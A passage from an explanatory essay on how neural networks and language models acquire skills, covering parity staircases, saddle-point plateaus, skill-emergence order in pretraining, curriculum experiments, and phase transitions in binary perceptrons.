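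A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new bit. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property because the first four terms already contain every bit in the last one. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ adds two new bits at once. Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network, trained under certain standard simplifying assumptions, can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has this property. The property is also sufficient, except for some rare functions whose symmetries make the training fail.

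In a second paper, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to functions with bigger steps. Put the terms in the most favourable order and count the new bits that each one adds. The largest count is the function's leap, L. They conjecture that, when every training step uses a fresh example, the number of steps grows as

d^max(L − 1, 1).

Each step also requires a calculation for every one of the d inputs, so total time grows as d^max(L, 2). With 100 input bits, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives:

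| Function | Leap | Training steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Adding two easier terms to x₁x₂x₃ makes training about a hundred times faster, although the network then has more to learn. The first two rows are equal because even the easiest functions take about d steps.

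The exponent comes from the size of the signal. At the start of training, the part of the gradient that points towards the k relevant bits of a product is about d^(−(k − 1)/2) in size. For three bits among 100, that is about 0.01. Detecting a signal of size ε in random noise takes roughly 1/ε² examples, or about 10,000 in this case.

The same reasoning may explain why the composite-only networks did so badly. A 16-bit parity has a leap of 16, which gives an estimate of 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, steps. If the four-bit parities are available as separate terms, the leap is 4 and the estimate falls to 64³, or about 260,000. These figures are only a guide, because Michaud and colleagues used a different training rule and the conjecture treats the number of relevant bits as small and fixed. The conjecture also covers little of the work that remains once the network has found the right bits. Abbe and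 colleagues point out that computing a long product can still be hard at that stage, and the second hidden layer may help with this.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks, but only for certain functions of inputs drawn from a bell curve instead of bits, and with a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) treats the general claim as unproved. For a single parity of bits, Kou, Gu and colleagues proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) that about dᵏ⁻¹ examples are enough. That matches the predicted exponent, although their training rule uses only the sign of each gradient.

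The exponent also depends on how the examples arrive. *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) studies inputs from a random walk, where each string differs from the previous one in at most one bit. If one bit flips and the parity changes, that bit must be one of the hidden ones. A learner that compares consecutive examples can therefore find the hidden positions one by one, without training on easier tasks first. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained on such comparisons can learn any function of k hidden bits from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, though the difficulty still grows exponentially with k.

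Reusing examples can also help. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) describes targets for which taking two gradient steps on the same data, instead of one, reduces the number of examples needed to about d. Abbe and colleagues expect reuse to lower the requirement to around d^max(L/2, 1), which would be 1,000 examples instead of 10,000 for x₁x₂x₃ and 100 bits.

These results narrow premise 1. Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another depends on the learner's method and the data as well as on the two skills. Similarly, a pupil taught through graphs may not need the algebra that another pupil relies on.

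### Why the loss stays flat and then falls

Abbe and colleagues also trained a network on a staircase with uneven steps: x₁, then the product of the first five bits, then of the first nine, then of the first fourteen. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, which were longest before the largest steps.

The plateaus come from saddle points. Training moves downhill on a loss landscape, and a saddle is like a mountain pass, where the ground is level but there is still a way down. Gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope, so it becomes very slow near a saddle and speeds up once it gets away. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a tree-shaped type of model learning parity. Its landscape has no false valleys to trap training, but it has a saddle that becomes flatter as the input gets longer, so the model can always make progress but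 may do so extremely slowly.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses the deep linear network, the simplest case that can be solved exactly. The network's layers only multiply and add, so stacking them gives it no more abilities than a single layer, but it still learns in bursts.

The data in their analysis break down into components, each a pattern that links inputs to outputs. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Let s be the strength of a component in the data and u its strength in the network so far. With one hidden layer, u is the product of two weights, a and b, which change at the rates

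da/dt = b(s − ab)/τ and db/dt = a(s − ab)/τ,

where τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight grows in proportion to the other. When both are tiny, neither can grow quickly, and this is the plateau. If the two are equal, the equations combine into

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ.

Growth is slow while u is near zero, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as u approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve. The time to reach half strength from a starting value u₀ is

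t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

If two components have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its strength at (τ/4) ln 1,999, or about 1.9τ, and the weaker one at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.5τ.

| Time | Stronger component, % learned | Weaker component, % learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 1τ | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 2τ | 60 | 5 |
| 3τ | 99 | 29 |
| 4τ | 100 | 75 |
| 5τ | 100 | 96 |

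Smaller starting weights make the curves look more sudden because they lengthen the wait without lengthening the rise. If both components start at a millionth, they reach half strength at about 3.6τ and 6.9τ, but the climb from 10% to 90% still takes 1.1τ for the stronger and 2.2τ for the weaker. With no hidden layer, the equation would be du/dt = (s − u)/τ, so learning would be fastest at the beginning and there would be no wait.

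In the exact solution, the components evolve independently, and the order in which the network learns them depends only on their strengths. Removing the stronger component from the data would leave the weaker one's curve unchanged. Learning the first component was therefore not a prerequisite for learning the second, though someone who saw only these curves might conclude that it was.

There is no phase transition here either, because the equation has no threshold and the same rule governs the flat part, the steep part and the levelling off. An S-shaped learning curve can therefore arise even if premises 1 and 4 are both false.

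The exact solution assumes specially chosen starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found it a good approximation for networks starting from small random weights, and also for a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that the nonlinear result might not hold for other problems.

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) applied the same equation to multitask parity, using five tasks that each involved three hidden bits out of 32. Only one control bit was on at a time, so no task was part of another, and some tasks came up more often than others. They fitted a single constant to a network learning one task, to allow for the extra time a real network needs to find the hidden bits. The equation then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of the five tasks. Performance on each task rose suddenly, in order of frequency,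 even though no task was a prerequisite for another.

### From linear networks to attention

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended the account to several other designs. The paper measures a network's complexity in units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan an image) or attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate one token to another). The best solution for a one-unit network also exists in a larger network, where it typically becomes a saddle. Training a large network can therefore pause at a one-unit solution, where the network behaves like a much smaller one, then escape, pause at a two-unit solution, and so on.

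They found two reasons why units join one at a time. In linear networks the cause is the data, because strong components grow faster than weak ones, as in the example above. In a simplified form of attention the cause is chance differences in the units' starting values. Growth there resembles dv/dt = v², so a small initial lead becomes enormous. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second has reached about 0.002.

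Plateaus from the two causes respond differently to changes in the network and the data. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the simplified attention model, because more random starting values leave smaller gaps between the largest ones, but it hardly affected the linear network. Making all the components equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened those in the attention model. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

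The pattern is common but not universal. Zhang and colleagues expect that networks using tanh, a standard S-shaped activation, generally don't move from saddle to saddle, and that most networks with large random starting weights don't either. Their analysis of how the weights move during training covers only two-layer networks, although their simulations of deeper ones often showed the same stages. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) have since analysed how deep networks using ReLU, a common activation, leave the first saddle. They found that the easiest way out also favours simple solutions, especially in the later layers.

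Learning the simple before the complex, in this sense, does not require later steps to build on earlier ones. A network may add a second unit that makes no use of the first, just as the weaker component in the linear network makes no use of the stronger one. In the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, by contrast, finding the second bit depends on having found the first. Both kinds of learning can produce a plateau followed by a drop, so the curve alone cannot distinguish them, but removing the earlier skill from the training data can. The linear network would still learn its weaker component at the usual time, while all 40 networks trained without the atomic parities failed to learn the composite.

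## The order in which language models acquire skills, and whether imposing an order helps

In the parity experiments, whether a network learned the parts or the whole first depended partly on how often each appeared in training. Ordinary language models train on text that isn't sorted by difficulty, so if they still acquire skills in a regular order, that order must come from the text, the network or the skills themselves.

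### An order nobody arranged

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues propose that skills emerge in a stable order during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, even if no order is imposed. Under this "implicit curriculum hypothesis", composite skills come after their parts, and the order is much the same in every model. This is close to premise 2, that learning systems acquire prerequisites first.

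They tested it with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a word in capitals, turning "run" into "running", translating a word into French and naming a country's capital. They chained tasks like these into 38 composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave the tasks to models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 published checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. A skill "emerged", whether suddenly or gradually, at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main analysis.

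The models learned to copy first. They then learned to do simple operations on strings, find facts in a passage and work out whom a pronoun refers to, followed by logic and simple world knowledge, and then arithmetic with several steps. Liu and colleagues compared the models' orders using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

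Part of this agreement comes from how they measured it. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last in its order, so two models agreed on every task that neither learned. Most composites that involved spelling a word backwards were probably in this group, since accuracy on them usually stayed at zero throughout training.

The fixed threshold matters more. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative one, dating each skill to the first checkpoint where the model reached some fraction of its own best score on that task. Agreement between models then dropped substantially:

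| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They defend the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach a relative one without being able to do the task. A model whose best score is 10%, for example, reaches half its best at 5%. That objection is fair, but a fixed threshold can make tasks learned over the same period look as if they were learned one after the other. Suppose a model starts and stops improving on two tasks at the same moments, and ends at 99% on one and 82% on the other. It will reach 80% later on the second task. So the correlation of 0.81 is good evidence that the same tasks are hard for different models, and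 weaker evidence that models learn them in the same order.

### Do the parts come first?

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In another 19 it emerged before one of them, which Liu and colleagues call a weak inversion, and in three it emerged before both, which they call a strong inversion. "No earlier" includes ties, which can easily occur when checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart.

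The scoring alone would produce much of this pattern. An answer of "RUNNING" counts only if the ending and the capitals are both right. If a model gets each right 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both right about 72% of the time. The two parts then pass the 80% threshold and the composite does not, even if learning the parts did not help the model learn the composite. The 54 cases fit premise 2, but we would expect roughly the same result without it.

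The 22 inversions are more informative because they go against the scoring. In each, a model could reliably do the whole task before at least one of its supposed parts. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter, and the test items may explain why. The simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence, such as "t" for "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words, so the simple task may well be the harder version of the skill. Some composites also have a shortcut. One asks for the first letter of the Spanish for "hello", which a model can get right without translating because "hola" also begins with "h".

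If that is the explanation, the strong inversions show that a researcher's way of dividing up a task may not match how a model performs it, not that models combine skills they lack. Gagné faced the same problem with his hierarchies for schoolchildren.

Frequency could also produce a stable order, since nearly any large collection of text requires copying more often than translation into Spanish. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. Two of their models, Amber and Crystal, have the same developers, but Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture oriented towards code. The orders in which they acquired skills still correlate at 0.87, although the same skills could be common in both datasets. Liu and colleagues used models that others had already trained, so they could not remove a component skill from the training data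 and see whether this impaired the composite skill, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity.

They did find a sign that combining skills takes something extra. For each task, they averaged a model's internal activity over the questions it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages also had similar learning curves, so they could predict a composite task's curve from the curves of other tasks, without testing the composite during training. Accuracy predicted from all the other tasks was off by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy predicted from only the simple tasks was off by 0.24. The predicted curves still matched the shape of the actual ones almost as well, with the average R² falling from 0.75 to 0.69. Progress on simple tasks thus gives a fair idea of when a model will improve on a composite task, but a poor idea of how accurate it will be.

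### School mathematics

School curricula provide an order of skills designed without language models in mind. In *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) wrote programs that generate problems for 44 standards, from kindergarten to eighth grade, in the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum that most American states use. They then tested checkpoints of Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters.

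After 28,000 training steps, the model did best on a kindergarten standard, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it did best on that standard, where it got 37% correct, and on two first-grade standards about word problems with numbers up to 20. So far, this matches the order in which American schools teach these skills. But around the middle of training, the model also began to do well on squares and cubes, a sixth-grade topic, although it never reached 30% on most of what schools teach in grades two to five.

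Only 7 of the 44 standards reached 30% by the end of training, which is too few to say much about order. The team later tested checkpoints of Olmo, a more recent open model developed by Ai2. According to Ai2's summary, *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025), the model tends to learn skills in an order that correlates with how schools teach them, starting with simple arithmetic and moving on to algebra.

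Finished models fit the school order loosely. Mishra and colleagues' 2024 tests of a range of models gave these averages:

| Grade | K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems correct | 87% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 70% | 59% | 78% | 57% | 38% |

Sixth-grade problems were easier for the models than fourth- or fifth-grade ones. Models with similar overall scores also differed greatly on individual skills. Gemma 7B and phi-2 scored 62% and 63% overall, but on a fourth-grade standard about arithmetic with large numbers, Gemma got 94% and phi-2 got 22%. On another fourth-grade standard, comparing fractions, Gemma got 19% and phi-2 got 90%. In knowledge space theory, the two models are in different states, and neither state contains the other. This is compatible with skills having prerequisites, since neither of these skills obviously requires the other,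 but no single sequence describes what both models learned.

The correlation with school order is also weak evidence about why models learn in that order. Sums within 5 have short answers, need few steps and come up often in ordinary text. A model would probably learn them early even if no later skill depended on them.

### An algebra learner that reuses its own solutions

Poesia and Goodman (2022), in *Peano*, came closer to testing dependence itself. They used an agent, a program that learns by trial and error, rather than a language model. It worked on problems from five sections of a beginning algebra course on Khan Academy, a free teaching website. The sections run from expressions such as 10 × (5 − 2) to equations such as 3x − 1 = 2. The agent solved problems by applying one basic rule at a time, such as a + b = b + a. It saw the problems in random order.

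Using only the basic rules, the agent mastered the first two sections and then stalled. Solving x + 1 = 10 with these rules takes nine steps. Random choices would solve x + 1 = 2 by the shortest route about once in a trillion attempts, so the agent had almost no successes to learn from.

Poesia and Goodman then let the agent look for patterns in its own solutions and save them as new moves, which they call tactics. One tactic replaces x + 0 with x wherever it appears. Tactics can contain other tactics, so the agent can build complicated moves out of simpler ones. After it learned 18 of them, it could solve a one-step equation in three moves, and the chance of finding that solution at random had risen from about one in a trillion to about one in a million. This version of the agent eventually solved every problem in all five sections.

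They then used the tactics to order the problems. One problem came before another if its solution used only some of the tactics in the other's solution. Many orders satisfy this rule, so they sampled 100, which were significantly closer to Khan Academy's order than random orders were. The match was not perfect, since the equation x + 0 = 2, for instance, could come very early because the agent can solve it directly from the basic rules.

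Finally, they trained a new agent on one of these orders. They split the problems into three blocks and added the next block whenever the agent solved 90% of the problems it had been given. It learned significantly faster than the first agent and reached the last section much earlier.

This is better evidence for premise 1 than any ranking of test scores, because the agent succeeded at the later sections only when it could build on its earlier solutions. The comparison with Khan Academy is less convincing, because it covers only five sections and Poesia and Goodman reconstructed the order from finished solutions instead of recording when the agent learned each kind of problem. A language model has no explicit list of saved moves, so we can't assume that its skills depend on one another the way the agent's do.

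The experiment suggests one reason a good order can help. An agent that learns from its own successes learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so time spent on very hard problems is wasted until it has the right tactics. A model that trains on worked solutions doesn't have this limitation, because its training data includes the answers.

### Starting small

Researchers were trying to teach networks in a deliberate order long before modern language models. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a small network could learn an artificial language with relative clauses if it started with simple sentences, but not if it saw the full language from the beginning. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to replicate this advantage in 1999, when their networks learned similar languages at least as well from the full language. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave the name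 "curriculum learning" to training on easy examples first, and reported that it helped networks recognise shapes and predict words.

Most curricula since then have sorted examples by difficulty rather than by prerequisite. Long division is harder than plotting a point, but learning to plot points doesn't help anyone divide. Mayee Chen and colleagues' *Skill-It!* (2023) instead draws a graph of skills. As Liu and colleagues describe it, an arrow from skill A to skill B means that training on data for A reduces the data needed to learn B. This is nearly the definition of a prerequisite used here, and unlike Liu and colleagues' own list of parts, it depends on how a model learns.

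Skill-It uses the graph to adjust how much data from each skill to include during training. On an artificial reasoning task, accuracy was 36.5 percentage points higher than with random sampling. On a large collection of ordinary language tasks, loss on a target skill was 13.6% lower than when training only on data for that skill with the same budget. The second result resembles the parity experiment, in which networks trained only on the composite task failed to learn it. However, Skill-It changes the proportions of the data as well as its timing, so these gains don't show that order matters by itself.

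Proportions also mattered in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*. Lee and colleagues built the composite task by nesting one modular exponential inside another. Models trained with examples of single exponentials could solve new composites without first seeing any composite examples, so the single-exponential examples did more than speed up learning.

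### Easy first, hard first or shuffled

To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to keep the examples the same and change only their sequence. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this when they fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions. Fine-tuning is further training, on a narrower set of examples, for a model that has finished pretraining. They sorted the problems in several ways, including by the number of reasoning steps in the solution.

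The table shows results for that ordering on two of their five tests, GSM8K (word problems at primary-school level) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | Test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
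| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |

Across three models and five tests, training on the shortest solutions first beat shuffling in 9 of 15 comparisons, and training on the longest first beat it in 12. Each test had only 512 problems, so the choice of problems alone makes each score uncertain by about two percentage points, and many of the differences are no bigger than that. Llama's gain of more than eight points on GSM8K is harder to explain this way, but it came from training on the longest solutions first.

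Jia and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that orders based on difficulty consistently do better than shuffling. On problems of the same type as the training set, for instance, Llama scored 59.6% after shuffled training and 54.5% after training with the shortest solutions first.

Another of their orderings is closer to what a tutor would do. They had each model attempt every problem several times, then sorted the problems by how inconsistent the results were. Starting with the problems a model solved only some of the time worked better than ending with them in 12 of 15 comparisons. A model may be ready to learn from these problems, as a student who can add is ready to learn multiplication.

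These results are weak evidence for or against prerequisites. All three models were already pretrained, so they probably had some grasp of the basic skills before the experiment began. Solving a five-step problem also doesn't necessarily require being able to solve any particular two-step problem. In either case, premise 1 gives no reason to expect an easy-first order to help.

### Changing the order of pretraining

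A curriculum might matter more in pretraining, when a model starts with no skills. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same passages in four different orders. One order was random. The other three sorted the passages by the age at which people usually learn the words in them, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. For a model with a billion parameters, they had the resources to test only the random order and the one based on verbs.

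To compare the course of training, they took 14 measurements of each network's weights at every checkpoint and fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five phases. A phase here is a stretch of training in which these measurements look similar, a much weaker notion than a phase in physics. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases under all four orders and differed only in how long they spent in each. This suggests that the broad course of training is hard to change by rearranging the text. But the phases describe only the weights, so two models could pass through the same phases and still learn skills in a different order.

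The order did affect small models late in training. With random order, the loss of models up to 160 million parameters fell and then began to rise. At the same time, the layer that turns a network's internal state into word predictions showed signs of running out of capacity. Models trained on sorted text largely avoided those signs. At 410 million parameters the difference almost disappeared, and Elgaar and Amiri don't treat the billion-parameter runs as evidence of any lasting advantage.

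The effects on particular skills were inconsistent. On grammar tests, sorting by verbs raised accuracy on one type of question containing words like "what" by about nine percentage points on average, though the 410-million-parameter model did not benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by the age at which people learn words made no consistent difference.

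In practice the order was not much like a childhood, because the low-scoring passages, which came first, tended to contain computer code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. Sorting by frequency also put a lot of code at the beginning and general web text near the end, so a model trained in that order may have done badly on "at most" because it saw less ordinary English early on. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-based order for one small model, the model lost much of its advantage in accuracy. Direction therefore matters, but the reversal also changed which types of text came first, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

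Timing can also affect learning for reasons unrelated to prerequisites. A finished model retains some of its training data better than the rest, depending on when in training the data appeared. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums* (2025) measured this in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, and found that the models performed significantly better when high-quality data came at the points they retained best. Some developers already save better data for later. OLMo 2, for example, had a long first stage of pretraining and then a shorter one with a larger share of high-quality text. If a model gets better at mathematics after such a stage, the reason may be that it retains recent material well, and not that it learned the prerequisites from earlier text.

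### Learning to combine skills

A model can have the skills a task requires and still fail to use them together. Mishra and colleagues added follow-ups to some of their questions that built on the first answer. Phi-2 solved 57% of problems on multiplying and dividing fractions, but only 8% when it also had to answer the follow-ups correctly. When asked to multiply its result by a third fraction, it tended to ignore the result and multiply all three numerators from scratch, which rarely worked.

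In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Developers now routinely use it after pretraining to improve reasoning. Since the model learns from its own attempts, it can only improve by building on what it can already do at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning is therefore a good setting for testing whether training can teach a model to combine existing skills.

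*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 1, 2, 3 and 8 and a target of 24, one solution is (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) and another is 2 × (8 + (3 + 1)). The first has two levels, because the model does two separate calculations and then multiplies their results. The second has three, because each calculation uses the result of the one before it.

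By tracking the structure of solutions, researchers can distinguish the ability to handle longer problems from the ability to put familiar pieces together in new ways. After reinforcement learning, the models could solve problems with more numbers than they had practised on and use solution structures they had not met in that training. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were reusing smaller calculations. This is good evidence that the models had not just memorised a few templates during reinforcement learning, although they may have seen similar expressions in pretraining.

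The models also mastered shallow, balanced structures before deep, unbalanced ones. They still had trouble with solutions like the second one above, where the nested part is on the right. A plausible reason is that a model writes from left to right, so it has to write "2 × (" before the calculation that makes this a good choice. The same solution written as ((3 + 1) + 8) × 2 requires the same arithmetic, so if the two versions differ in difficulty, the arithmetic skills involved can't explain why.

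*Composition-RL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to pairs of mathematics problems, chained so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12, and the second is to find how long a cyclist takes to ride that many kilometres at 8 kilometres an hour. The model receives a reward only for the final answer, 1.5 hours, but it will rarely reach that answer without solving the first problem, so the reward indirectly encourages it to solve both. Models trained on pairs did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems.

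This could mean the models had learned a general skill of carrying one result into the next problem. But they also improved on unchained tests, and that alone would help with chains. If a model's accuracy on single problems rises from 80% to 85%, its expected accuracy on chains of three rises from about 51% to 61%, even if it is no better at connecting them.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that most research on combining skills has used examples in a model's input or supervised fine-tuning, and says it is still unclear whether models can combine learned skills in new ways at test time. A cleaner test would compare two models that are equally accurate on single problems, only one of which has practised on chains of problems. If that model did better on longer chains, the reason could not be greater accuracy on single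 problems.

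## What a phase transition is, and which learning systems have one

Under Premise 4, the sudden arrival of a higher skill is a phase transition. A steep curve alone does not meet physicists' strict definition of that term.

### Water, magnets and infinite size

When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 as the temperature passes 100°C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. Density can serve as the order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero in one phase and clearly above zero in the other.

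Boiling is a first-order transition, which means the order parameter jumps. Two phases can exist side by side at the transition point, as water and steam do in a kettle. First-order transitions also often show hysteresis. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, even though ice melts at 0°C.

A magnet, by contrast, loses its magnetism in a continuous transition, which means the magnetisation never jumps. In cold iron, the magnetic fields of most atoms point the same way. As the iron warms, the overall magnetisation shrinks smoothly, reaches zero at about 770°C and stays there. The magnetisation curve has a sharp corner at 770°C, and random fluctuations become very large near that temperature.

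Strictly speaking, the jump and the corner exist only in an infinitely large system. Suppose a system has N parts and two phases, A and B, and the probability of finding it in phase B is

1 / (1 + e^(−Nx)),

where x is the distance of the control parameter from the transition point. The factor N is there because every part contributes to the advantage of one phase over the other.

| Parts, N | Phase B at x = −0.01 | Phase B at x = 0 | Phase B at x = 0.01 |
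|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 50% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 99.995% |

For any finite system size N, the curve is smooth, and it becomes a true step only as N grows without limit. A glass of water has roughly 10²⁵ molecules, so the difference is too small to see. Neural networks and training sets are far smaller, so the difference matters for them.

A crossover is a steep change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. For example, if N in the formula is replaced with a fixed 100, every row of the table becomes the same as the second row. A researcher who studied only a system of 100 parts could not tell the transition from the crossover, because the two curves are identical at that size.

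Physicists test for a phase transition with a method called finite-size scaling. They choose a size variable and an order parameter, measure the order parameter at several sizes, and check whether its change gets sharper around a common point as size increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets a similar standard for deep learning. The order parameter should track a mechanism that researchers understand, and the change should become sharper or more stable as they vary quantities such as the amount of data or the width of the network.

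The control parameter can be something other than temperature. In percolation, it is the share of possible links present in a random network, and in learning it could be the amount of data, a training setting or the number of training steps. The cusp model of children's developmental stages has jumps and hysteresis but no size variable, so even clear hysteresis in a child would not establish a phase transition in this sense.

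### A perceptron that jumps to perfection

The clearest proven case in learning involves the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sign of the total, "positive" or "negative". In this case, every weight is either +1 or −1. A "teacher" perceptron with N hidden weights labels random examples, and a "student" has to work out the weights from the labeled examples. The control parameter is α, the number of examples per weight, and the size variable is N.

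A counting argument shows why the student's performance jumps. Consider all the students that match the teacher on a share s of their weights. For large N there are about e^(N·H(s)) of them, where

H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s).

Each of them gives the teacher's answer to a random example with probability 1 − θ/π, where cos θ = 2s − 1. After αN examples, the expected number that have made no mistakes is therefore about

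exp(N[H(s) + α ln(1 − θ/π)]).

If the part in square brackets is positive, exponentially many wrong students still fit the data. If it is negative, the number that fit falls to zero as N grows. Setting the bracketed part to zero gives the amount of data needed to eliminate each group.

| Weights that match the teacher | Chance of agreeing on one example | Examples per weight needed to eliminate the group |
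|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 67% | 1.39 |
| 85% | 75% | 1.45 |
| 95% | 86% | 1.28 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.85 |

The last group of students that the data eliminate matches the teacher on about 85% of the weights and still gets a quarter of new examples wrong. Better students make fewer errors, so each is harder to rule out, but there are so few of them that the data have already eliminated them. Once the 85% group is gone, only the teacher's own weights remain. The error rate on new examples for a student that fits all the data therefore drops from a quarter to zero, and the drop becomes sharper as N grows because N multiplies the exponent.

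The largest value this calculation gives is 1.448 examples per weight. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin (1992) proved that the expected number of wrong students falls from huge to negligible at that ratio. This improved on the 2.08 examples per weight that Baum and Lyuu (1991) had proved sufficient in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*. But the expected number is an average, and it overstates the data needed because a few unlucky sets of examples leave so many wrong students that they dominate it.

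For a typical set of examples the threshold is lower. Györgyi calculated in 1990 that it is about 1.245, using the replica method, a physics technique that was not rigorous at the time. The same year, *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, by Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, also reported a discontinuous transition and showed that, over a range of α, perfect generalisation coexists with a second state in which a learner can get stuck. Such coexistence is typical of first-order transitions. Kinzel's review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* also compares the transition to first-order transitions in solids, and describes a similar jump when training is very noisy.

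Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formula is correct. They put the threshold at about 1.249, while *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) still gives 1.245. The difference probably comes from evaluating the formula numerically.

This is a true phase transition in learning, but it supports the analogy much less than it might seem to. The task has no component skills, so only examples accumulate. The jump also occurs as the number of examples increases, and it concerns what those examples determine, not how a student improves during training. Barbier and colleagues found that the efficient algorithm they studied needs about 1.493 examples per weight. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data uniquely determine the right answer, but the researchers knew of no efficient method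 for finding it.

The jump also depends on the weights being discrete. When weights can vary continuously, there are always students slightly closer to the teacher, and Sompolinsky and colleagues found that the error eventually falls smoothly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Barbier and colleagues saw no transition when they replaced the ±1 weights with weights that were either zero or drawn from a bell curve. Ordinary neural networks have effectively continuous weights, so the binary perceptron is not a good model of them.

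The type of question matters too. Barbier and colleagues also studied a perceptron with ±1 weights that outputs only whether its total, ignoring the sign, is above a cut-off. When the cut-off makes both answers equally common, the best possible student goes from random guessing to perfection at exactly one example per weight. No student could learn the rule from fewer examples, since each label carries at most one bit and each weight holds one bit. In practice the rule is very hard to learn. A network with two hidden layers learned it only approximately, even with far more data.

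### A threshold for finding a feature

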